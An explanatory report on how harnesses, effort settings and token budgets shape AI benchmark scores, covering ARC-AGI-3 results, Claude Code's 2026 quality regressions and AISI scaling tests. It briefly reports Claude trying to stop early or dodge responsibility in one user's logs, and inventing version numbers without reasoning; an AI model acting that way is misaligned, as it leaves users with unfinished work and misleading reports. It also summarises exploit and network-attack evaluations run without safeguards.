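ARC Prize then ran Astra both ways, at all six effort levels. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness adds the features that the model's own developer designed for managing context, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for the games it does not publish (costs rounded to the nearest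 $100):

| Effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, max and high, but the gap is nearly as large when both harnesses run at max. Effort greatly affects the score in the Standard harness but hardly changes it with the adapter. Astra scored much higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did at max effort without the adapter. A tester who raised the effort in the Standard harness would have seen the score rise to 62.7%, with no sign that changing the software could add another 36 points.

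Higher effort also didn't cost more. In the Standard harness, the run at max effort was the cheapest, and with the adapter, the cost fell steadily as effort rose. Each result comes from a single run, which may be why "none" beat "low" in the Standard harness.

ARC Prize treats the Standard scores as comparable because every model gets the same interface. If OpenAI and Anthropic each supplied their own memory software, a difference between their models' scores could come from the software, the model or both. The tester also cannot see some of what the adapter preserves, because OpenAI does not reveal its models' private reasoning. And ARC Prize holds that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under the minimal conditions.

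OpenAI argues that the minimal conditions are artificial, because it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. A customer who read the 62.7% score would expect too little of Astra on a long task.

That argument is persuasive for customers, as long as nobody built the harness for the test. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use but rejects harnesses custom-made for the benchmark, according to Noqta. With one custom harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. Retained reasoning and compaction are not specific to these games, and Astra's near-perfect score covers games that ARC Prize has not published.

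ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting patrols. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

### How OpenAI presented the scores

The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's score as 99.9% in a table with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The two lower scores came from the Standard harness. A footnote stated that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but didn't mention that the other two models ran without those settings.

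This comparison misled people. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had set 99.9% against 7.8% without the caveat. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, still an enormous improvement. The Claude figure is a doubtful measure of what Opus 5 can do, since the model cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia. OpenAI knew that the two settings could triple a score, because it had measured their effect on Sol only five weeks earlier. It could have printed both of Astra's results, as ARC Prize did. It chose to leave one out, which flattered Astra, though the footnote and ARC Prize's simultaneous publication make it hard to call this concealment.

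Several other numbers in the post changed within hours. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Some changes were unfavorable to OpenAI, including higher scores for two Claude models on a medical benchmark.

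An early draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which is the adapter's score at max effort. The published 99.9% is the adapter's score at high effort, so OpenAI probably replaced one run with another. OpenAI says in the post's small print that scores are "the maximum at any effort". Taking the maximum of six noisy runs favours a lucky one, although here it added only 1.3 points.

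OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of the available models' performance. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspected "benchmaxxing", the practice of re-running tests under different conditions to get a higher score. They also complained that Astra's system card barely described the test for false statements and omitted the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes because the model, harness and grading often change in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to explain what had changed whenever they revise a score. Such an explanation would have let readers distinguish the correction of an error from a re-run that produced a better score.

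Meta faced a similar charge in 2025, when it denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by testing an internal version instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Nobody at OpenAI has made a comparable admission about o3 or Astra.

### Could a customer buy the setting?

A practical way to judge an announced score is to ask whether customers could buy the setting that produced it, and at what price. Customers could not buy the settings behind o3's December scores, even the modest one that produced the 75.7%. ARC Prize said that every compute tier of the released o3 was smaller than the version it had tested, BusinessGhana reported.

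Astra's 99.9% score passes because retained reasoning and compaction are documented features that any developer can turn on. The 99.9% run also cost about $7,000 less than the 62.7% run. The Next Web objects that an assembled system earned the score, while OpenAI sells a model. This objection applies somewhat to developers who build on the model with a bare harness, but much less to people who use Codex, where OpenAI has already assembled the system.

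Developers can also pay to run several copies of a model at once. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% as a single agent and 91.9% with sub-agents. The 3.1-point gain eliminated more than a quarter of the failures. Whether that is worth paying for depends on how many extra tokens the sub-agents use, which can't be worked out from the two scores.

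OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal benchmark of recent software vulnerabilities from 5.5% to 11.5%. It then told Forlini that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy, and that it was looking into restoring the original figure. A later version of the launch post gives 5.5%.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran it without the safeguards in the public product. The public version refuses to write such attacks, so the score greatly overstates what a customer can get it to do. The score is still worth publishing because it is more useful than one measured with the safeguards on to a regulator who wants to know what would happen if someone stole the model or got around its safeguards.

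ARC Prize has required a measure of efficiency with every reported result since the o3 preview. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and joins the points for one model at different reasoning levels. This gives a capability curve with dollars in place of tokens, so a reader can see whether a high score came from an expensive run. In its testing policy, as of November 2026, ARC Prize also commits to labelling the two harnesses and reporting their results separately.

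The same policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, and according to its notes, the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than that. All twelve of Astra's runs cost more. If ARC Prize enforced the cap strictly, its chart would leave out the results for which readers most need to see the cost.

Dollars are also an imperfect measure of compute. ARC Prize uses retail prices, which a developer can change without altering the model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reported that Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as Sol, so runs of equal length by the two models would appear far apart on the chart. The shifting estimates for o3 show the same weakness. ARC Prize's table for the preview avoided it by also giving token counts.

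Prices are least helpful to subscribers, who pay a monthly fee and never see a price for the setting behind an answer. The operator can lower that setting without changing the fee, as OpenAI later did with GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort. OpenAI also cautions that ChatGPT may respond slightly differently from the versions it tested, because the system prompts and tools differ.

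## Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol: reasoning effort lowered after release

In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting in Claude Code, its programming tool, and then made two other changes that also worsened the tool's work. Anthropic later published the dates and causes, so the episode is unusually well documented. Users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar complaint in July, but there is much less evidence about that case.

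### Three changes to Claude Code

On 23 April 2026, after weeks of complaints, Anthropic published its findings in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traced the problems to three changes:

| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
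| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API, which developers use to send requests directly to a model. A developer who called Opus 4.6 through the API in late March got the same performance as before, while a Claude Code user could get worse results from the same weights under the same name.

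In the first change, Anthropic deliberately traded some capability for speed. Claude Code sends an effort value with each request, and Anthropic set the default to high when it released Opus 4.6 in February. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that this used up their allowance. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks, so Anthropic made medium the default.

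Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium, even though they could have raised the effort with one command. The default therefore determined how capable Claude Code was for most customers. Anthropic later called lowering the default "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed the change.

Anthropic intended the second change to save time and money. A language model retains nothing between requests, so Claude Code resends the conversation history each time, including the reasoning behind earlier edits. To avoid reprocessing it, Anthropic keeps a processed copy, or cache, for a limited time. When a user returned after an hour away, the cache had expired and Anthropic had to process the whole history again. Anthropic planned to delete the old reasoning once, at that point, to leave less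 to process.

Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude also lost its reasoning about the current task. As it worked, it had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed that it was forgetful and repeated itself. According to OpenAI, discarded reasoning also contributed to GPT-5.6 Sol's low first score on ARC-AGI-3.

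Because of the deletions, each request also no longer matched the cached copy. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected. These users were also getting worse work, and raising the effort setting would not have restored the lost reasoning. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained in April that Claude Code was sloppy and repeated mistakes even at max effort. The caching fault might explain this, but the lower default can't.

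The third change was an instruction in the system prompt, the text that Claude Code sends before the user's messages. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps it on hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no loss in performance during several weeks of internal testing. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, and one evaluation showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not state how many runs it used or whether it meant 3 percentage points.

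Anthropic began investigating in early March but took weeks to work out what was wrong. The changes reached different users at different times, which made the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual ones. The caching bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. It passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints reflected real problems caused by the harness, not the models.

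### Whether Anthropic hid the cut

Critics accused Anthropic of secretly lowering the default reasoning effort. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, wrote that the company had "quietly" made the change and reported that many users felt Anthropic had not drawn their attention to it.

Anthropic announced the change in a release note, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*. It said that Opus 4.6 now defaulted to medium effort for Max and Team subscribers, who could change the setting at any time. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, posted about the setting on X on 6 March, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). In a later Hacker News comment, under the name bcherny, he added that Claude Code had shown users a dialog that let them opt out, and had displayed the effort level the first few times they opened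 the program.

Some users still missed the change. One person who replied to Cherny had not known about it until the quality of the work "nosedived", and estimated that putting it right had taken about a day. The release note called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" without mentioning the slightly lower intelligence found in Anthropic's own tests. A user could read the note and reasonably conclude that nothing important had changed.

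The notices also don't make clear which users were on which setting. The March note named Max and Team subscribers. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* (2026) reported that the changelog entry for 7 April announced a higher default for Team and Enterprise customers, people using an API key, and people reaching Claude through three cloud platforms. That list leaves out Max and Pro subscribers, but Anthropic's later account dates the reversal to 7 April and mentions no exceptions. Nolan reported in mid-April that Pro subscribers using Cowork or the Claude desktop app could not change the default.

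The instruction to write less is better described as a silent change. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists dozens of changes for 16 to 18 April, including changes to display colours, but not this one. Programmers adjust system prompts often and may not think an added line is worth announcing. But this one lowered performance, and users had no notice of it.

Many critics thought, with some reason, that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. In late March, to manage demand, Anthropic had made subscribers use up their five-hour session limits faster at busy times, and it expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would otherwise have avoided. Flat fees also give an operator a reason to economise. One subscriber's usage in March would have cost an estimated $42,121 at pay-as-you-go prices, while the subscriptions cost $400.

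Anthropic denied to Axios that the lower default had anything to do with compute constraints or Mythos, a larger model it was then testing. Cherny said users had complained that Claude used too many tokens. Using fewer tokens makes a user's allowance last longer and also frees Anthropic's chips, so outsiders cannot tell from the setting which motive mattered more. Anthropic's explanation fits its published account, and nobody has produced internal evidence against it.

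Anthropic also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is consistent with the evidence if "model" means the weights, which did not change. But Anthropic did intentionally choose a default that was slightly less capable in its own tests, and a customer who uses "model" to mean the whole product could easily think the statement rules that out. Calling the statement deceptive would be unfair, because Anthropic described the choice openly in the same post. The caching fault was an honest error, and the length instruction was a deliberate change that Anthropic had not tested broadly enough.

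### What one team's logs showed

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD. On 2 April, she filed an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, arguing that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. According to VentureBeat, she based her argument on 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls.

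The same counts appear in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a write-up by another GitHub user, benvanik (2026), who said Claude had produced it from "my extensive data". The two posts evidently describe the same logs, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Claude Code stopped saving the text of Claude's reasoning in early March, so the analysis used an estimate of its length based on the signature, a string of characters that Anthropic attaches to each block of reasoning. In 7,146 earlier blocks that had both the text and a signature, the correlation between their lengths was 0.97. By this estimate, the median block had about 2,200 characters of reasoning from 30 January to 8 February, 720 in late February, and 600 after 12 March.

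Most of that decline happened before Anthropic lowered the default, so the effort cut can't be the main cause. Reasoning was already down 67% in late February, and it fell only about another 17% from then to the period after 12 March. A more likely cause is adaptive thinking, which lets the model determine how long to reason and became the default on 9 February. The baseline is also a problem because it starts on 30 January, before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so some of it must come from an older model.

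Claude's behaviour also changed. In the logs, it read 6.6 files for every file it edited up to 12 February, but 2.0 after 8 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. User interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls, and then to 11.4 in late March. One would expect such changes from a model that plans less.

But the work had changed at the same time. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at once and made 1,498 requests. In March, he ran five to ten or more at once, across ten projects, and made 119,341 requests. Some of the new projects may have needed more edits and less reading, and a person supervising ten agents may interrupt them for different reasons than a person supervising two. The write-up mentions the increase, but its before-and-after tables do not correct for it.

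One of its most striking figures comes from a script benvanik wrote to catch Claude when it tried to stop early or avoid responsibility. The script fired 173 times in 17 days after 8 March and never before. This is also one of its weakest figures, because benvanik wrote the script in response to these incidents, so the earlier zero may mean only that nobody was counting such incidents yet.

The data give little support to the write-up's suggestion that Anthropic was giving Claude less time to think when its servers were busy. After early March, the estimated reasoning was about 18% shorter in the evening and at night than during American working hours, the opposite of what users had suspected. The estimate for the best hour, 1 a.m., came from only 13 blocks of reasoning.

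Cherny disputed the main conclusion of Laurenzo's analysis. He wrote that the saved text had disappeared because Anthropic had hidden the reasoning from the interface to reduce delays, and that this did not affect the reasoning itself. He also named adaptive thinking and the lower effort default as changes that would have reduced reasoning. His first point is a fair answer to anyone who thought the missing text meant Claude had stopped reasoning, but it does not explain the February decline, which the analysis measured while the text was still visible. The two changes he named could explain that decline, and by citing them he largely accepted that Claude was reasoning less.

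Adaptive thinking may also have caused mistakes. In another Hacker News comment, Cherny reported on five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. Claude had invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, on turns where it had not reasoned at all, but had answered correctly on turns with deep reasoning. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One user found this helped enormously, while another still got poor results.

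Anthropic's April account does not list adaptive thinking among its three causes, so it explains the problems from March onwards much better than it explains the February decline in Laurenzo's data.

### A benchmark drop that proved little

On 12 April, a company called BridgeMind posted that Opus 4.6's score on BridgeMind's test of how often models make things up had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, dropping the model from second place to tenth. The post, which spread widely, presented this as proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model, meaning deliberately weakened it.

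Okoth (2026) reported in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* that Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, looked at the underlying results and called the comparison "incredibly bad science". The first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. On the 6 tasks in both runs, Claude's score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that drop came from one invented answer. BridgeMind had not repeated the runs.

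Even if the tasks had been equally hard, the samples were too small. Treating each task as simply right or wrong, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.833 × 0.167 / 6 + 0.683 × 0.317 / 30) ≈ 0.17,

or 17 percentage points. The drop was 15 points, so it was smaller than the typical error from chance alone. If tasks could earn partial credit, the error would be somewhat smaller, but 6 tasks would still be far too few.

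The date doesn't fit Anthropic's account either. By 12 April, Anthropic had restored the default and fixed the caching bug but had not yet added the length instruction. If BridgeMind tested Opus 4.6 through the API, none of the three changes would have affected the result, whatever the date. The users who shared the post were right that Claude Code had become worse, but this benchmark was poor evidence for it.

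### GPT-5.6 Sol and the "juice" number

OpenAI's users looked for changes in effort differently, by asking a model how much "juice" it had. Most of OpenAI's closed models will answer, so the blog post *What is reasoning* suggests that their prompts include an effort entry called "juice", similar to the one in gpt-oss's prompts. OpenAI does not offer juice as a setting.

In July 2026, users took a drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's "juice" number as a sign that OpenAI had lowered the model's reasoning effort after release. When the number later rose, they took it as a sign that OpenAI had restored the earlier effort. Most accounts came from sites that collect other people's posts, and the values they gave remain unconfirmed.

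A model's report of its own juice number is weak evidence. If the number is in its prompt, the model can usually copy it, but if it isn't, the model may make one up. A user can check this by asking in many new sessions at each effort level. If the answers are consistent and rise whenever the user selects a higher level, the model is probably reading a real setting. Even then, the same number could mean something different to an updated version of Sol. A fall in the reported number would be much stronger evidence of lowered effort if the model also used fewer reasoning tokens on the same questions.

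The evidence is clearer for another cut that month, to Sol's context window in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to reports collected in *The 272K Reality* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex had allowed Sol 372,000 tokens since the model's preview in June, but from 13 July it allowed 272,000. Codex reserves 5% of the window, so the usable context fell by 27%, from 353,400 to 258,400 tokens. OpenAI's specification for the model lists 1,050,000.

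In its release notes of 18 July, OpenAI explained briefly that it had "corrected" the context windows of Sol and its two sister models to 272,000 tokens. Vaughan points out that OpenAI charges double for input and one and a half times as much for output once a prompt exceeds that length, and concludes that the limit is about billing. If so, it may partly protect customers, since another GitHub user had complained that the old default could take a session over the threshold. But the change also cut the amount of material Sol could consider at once by about a quarter, so on long programming jobs Codex had to summarise earlier work sooner.

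Codex also slowed down. One user's daily figures show that the average time per request rose from 18 seconds on 12 July to 59 seconds on 19 July. The slowest tenth of requests took more than 33 seconds on the first date and more than 154 seconds on the second. Vaughan attributes the slowdown and the smaller context to the same strain on OpenAI's servers. That is plausible, because new customers were arriving and extra summaries mean extra requests, but one user's measurements are not enough to confirm it.

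### Where an outsider has to test

Detecting such changes requires testing the product that customers use. Throughout March and April, even a perfect test of Opus 4.6 through the API would have revealed no problem. A test through Claude Code with effort set to high would not have detected the lower default. A test that started a new session for every question would have missed the caching fault, which appeared only after an hour's break.

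The tester also needs results from before the change, so testing has to begin before there is any reason for suspicion. A useful archive would include the exact questions, full replies, token counts, date and product version. The tester should leave all settings at their defaults in one set of runs and set them to fixed values in another. If only the default results change, the operator has probably altered a default. If both sets change, the cause is more likely to be the harness, the system prompt or the model.

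### Counting tokens

Checking token counts is often the easiest way to detect a change in effort. Replies through Anthropic's API include a field for the number of output tokens used for reasoning, according to Anthropic's guide to extended thinking. The counts vary a lot from reply to reply, but a change in effort can change them by a large proportion.

Suppose that the natural logarithm of the token count has a standard deviation σ of 1. About two thirds of replies would then be between 0.37 and 2.7 times the typical length. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that multiplies the typical length by *r*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about

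*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln *r*)²

replies before the change and the same number after it. If the typical length halves, *n* is about 33. If it falls by 20%, *n* is about 315. Asking the same questions both times reduces these numbers further, because some of the variation comes from the questions.

A lower token count does not show that the answers are worse. A new version might reach the same answers with less reasoning, and a length instruction will shorten replies even if it does no harm. Answers can also get worse without the count falling. For example, the caching fault removed old reasoning from Claude's context, but this need not reduce the number of new tokens Claude writes. Token counts are best used to decide when to run a proper test of accuracy.

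### Measuring a fall in accuracy

A small fall in accuracy takes far more runs to detect. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks before a change and 57% after it. For independent runs that either succeed or fail, the number needed in each period is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The value *z*₁ = 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and *z*₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if it has really happened (this chance is the test's power). Putting in the numbers gives

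*n* = 7.85 × (0.240 + 0.245) / 0.0009 ≈ 4,200.

The tester therefore needs about 8,400 runs in all. If each one is a programming task that costs 50 cents, the comparison costs about $4,200. The number of runs depends heavily on the size of the fall, because the difference is squared:

| Success rate falls from 60% to | Runs needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 59% | about 37,800 |
| 57% | about 4,200 |
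| 55% | about 1,530 |
| 50% | about 385 |

With 100 runs in each period, a tester can reliably detect only a fall of about 19 points or more. Most before-and-after comparisons posted by individual users include far fewer runs, so they could reveal a very large fall but not one as small as Anthropic measured for its length instruction.

The figure of 4,200 assumes that the tester draws a question at random for every run. Fewer runs are needed if the tester asks every question in a fixed set equally often in both periods. Differences in difficulty between the questions then cancel out, leaving only the variation between repeated attempts at the same question. For example, if the model has a 95% success rate on 60% of the questions and a 7.5% success rate on the rest, its average is still 60%, but the variance per run falls from 0.24 to about 0.056. If that variance stays much the same after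 the change, about 1,000 runs in each period are enough. The result applies only to those questions, so the test could miss a change that mainly affects other kinds of work.

The questions also have to be able to reveal the change. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Every number in that test was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that the March version almost always called numbers prime and the June version almost always called them not prime. The model's behaviour had changed dramatically, but even the March version could hardly tell primes from other numbers. A fixed test set that included both would have shown this.

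### Comparing the replies themselves

A tester who only wants to know whether something has changed can compare the text of the replies without grading them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a method for this. The tester collects several replies to each prompt from two sources, such as a company's API and a trusted copy of the model, and calculates how similar the replies are. If both sources run the same model in the same way, two replies from different sources should be about as similar as two from the same source.

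The test uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. If *k*(*a*, *b*) is the similarity of two replies, *x* and *x*′ are replies from the first source, and *y* and *y*′ are replies from the second, its square is

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where E stands for the average. To find out whether a result could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and see how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

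The best version of the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as lower numerical precision, using an average of 10 replies per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave replies distributed differently from those of the weights Meta had released.

Llama suits this method because anyone can download the weights and run a trusted copy. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do that for Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the tester has to compare against replies saved earlier. The test would also detect harmless style changes and improvements, so a positive result shows only that the operator changed something. The tester still needs graded tasks to find out whether the product became worse.

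### Changes that reach only some users

Operators often try a new setting on some of their customers first. In August 2026, some users claimed that Anthropic was testing reduced effort on a subset of accounts. This is unconfirmed, but Anthropic does run experiments in Claude Code. According to VentureBeat, when users complained that Claude Code was keeping cached text for five minutes instead of an hour, Cherny explained that Anthropic was testing different cache rules and that people who turned off usage reporting could fall back to the shorter time. Two subscribers using the same model could therefore have had different run-time settings without knowing it.

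A change that reaches only some users is very hard to detect in pooled results. If a new setting lowers accuracy from 60% to 57% for one user in five, the average over all users falls by only 0.6 points, and detecting that would take about 105,000 runs before the change and as many after it. After the April episode, Anthropic promised to gradually roll out any change that might reduce intelligence, so that it could catch problems earlier. This should protect customers, but it also makes a change harder for outsiders to detect during the rollout.

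Frequent testing, on the other hand, produces false alarms. A person who runs an independent test every day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, even if nothing changes. If thousands of users run their own tests, every day some will see an alarming drop by chance, and those users are the most likely to post about it. A tester can reduce this risk by fixing the number of runs in advance, requiring stronger evidence when running many tests, and repeating any surprising result on new runs.

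A group can check whether effort is being changed for only some users by sending the same prompts from many accounts on the same day and comparing the accounts. If effort differs between them, their average token counts should fall into two clusters. The group can then test accuracy separately in each cluster, where about 4,200 runs per cluster would again be enough to detect the full 3-point difference.

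## The UK AI Security Institute's tests at rising token budgets

When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, it made the product less capable without changing the models' weights. In several rounds of tests in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far models' performance rises with larger token budgets, first on hacking tasks and then on software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge.

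AISI published the first results in March, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, each ran a set of private tasks with unusually large token budgets. Older models had often got stuck early, so extra tokens mostly made a test more expensive. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allowed. In June, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the same was true outside cybersecurity.

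### How the June study worked

The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model attempted five benchmarks. FrontierMath covers mathematics, and TerminalBench covers command-line tasks. SWE-Bench Pro tests changes to real software projects. HealthBench tests replies to medical questions against criteria written by doctors. Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist questions from many academic fields.

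McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's results from two hacking tests, which brought the number of models to 12. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

The budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per run for Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million for The Last Ones. These totals include everything the model reads and writes. An agent rereads its history at every turn, so it can use 10 million tokens while writing only a small fraction of that.

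To help the model use such a large budget, the harness replaced earlier turns with a summary written by the model whenever the running history passed 130,000 tokens. It also let the model submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each answer, the harness prompted the model to refine it or try a substantially different approach. The run ended if the model submitted three equivalent answers in a row.

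In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the model was told whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other half, it was told only that its answer had been saved. Each model ran five times per task under each condition, always at a high effort setting. The researchers did not retrain any model, although further training can also draw out hidden ability.

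### How to calculate a capability curve

Suppose that run *i* ends with a score of *s*_i, which is 1 if the model solved the task and 0 if it didn't, and that the model first reached this score after κ_i tokens. The run's own curve is

*S*_i(*t*) = *s*_i if κ_i ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

The capability curve is the average over all *N* runs:

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *S*_i(*t*).

On a pass-or-fail benchmark, *S*(*t*) is therefore the share of runs in which the model finds a correct answer within *t* tokens. If three of five runs succeed, after 0.8, 3 and 9 million tokens, the curve is at 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. The tester needs only one set of long runs to draw the whole curve.

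With this method, the score at 1 million tokens comes from interrupting runs that were allowed to continue. Carlon and colleagues' comparison of effort settings suggests that a model set up for a 1-million-token job might do better than the curve shows. If so, the curve exaggerates how much the larger budget helps.

To find out whether a curve is still rising when the test ends, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its growth at the cap:

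*g* = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2).

Here *y*(cap) is the score at the largest budget and *y*(cap/2) is the score at half that budget. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts the gain from the last doubling into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the score rises from 57% to 60% over the last doubling, *g* is about 10. The researchers call growth weak when *g* is below 1.

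An almost flat curve can count as "still improving at the cap", because very little late progress is enough to put it above that line. Two successes in the second half of the budget are enough on TerminalBench, where each model made 430 runs under each condition, and one is enough on FrontierMath, with 60 runs.

By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks and three of five on The Last Ones. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench, every model plateaued within the budget testers normally use. Models can also plateau for different reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have plateaued because it could get no further, while Mythos Preview, a much stronger Anthropic model, had already completed most of the steps.

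### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table shows how much the average score rose between a typical published budget and the largest budget in the study. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
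| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath gain is large but uncertain. The test used only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 percentage points, so the gain amounts to about one and a half more problems solved per model. The problems are also public, so newer models may have seen some in training.

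TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because the token budget increased by only 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, its curve was rising faster than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. The curves for SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, by contrast, were close to flat.

The measured gain depends heavily on the starting budget, and the researchers had to estimate some of the usual budgets. Of the 61 sources they checked, 42 gave no token limit. TerminalBench limits time instead, allowing between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours depending on the task. The researchers estimated its usual budget from their own runs, which had used between 932,000 and 7.3 million tokens by those times. They measured the gain from the top of this range. But the median time limit is 15 minutes, so the usual budget for most tasks is probably much nearer the bottom, and a larger budget would help more than the table shows.

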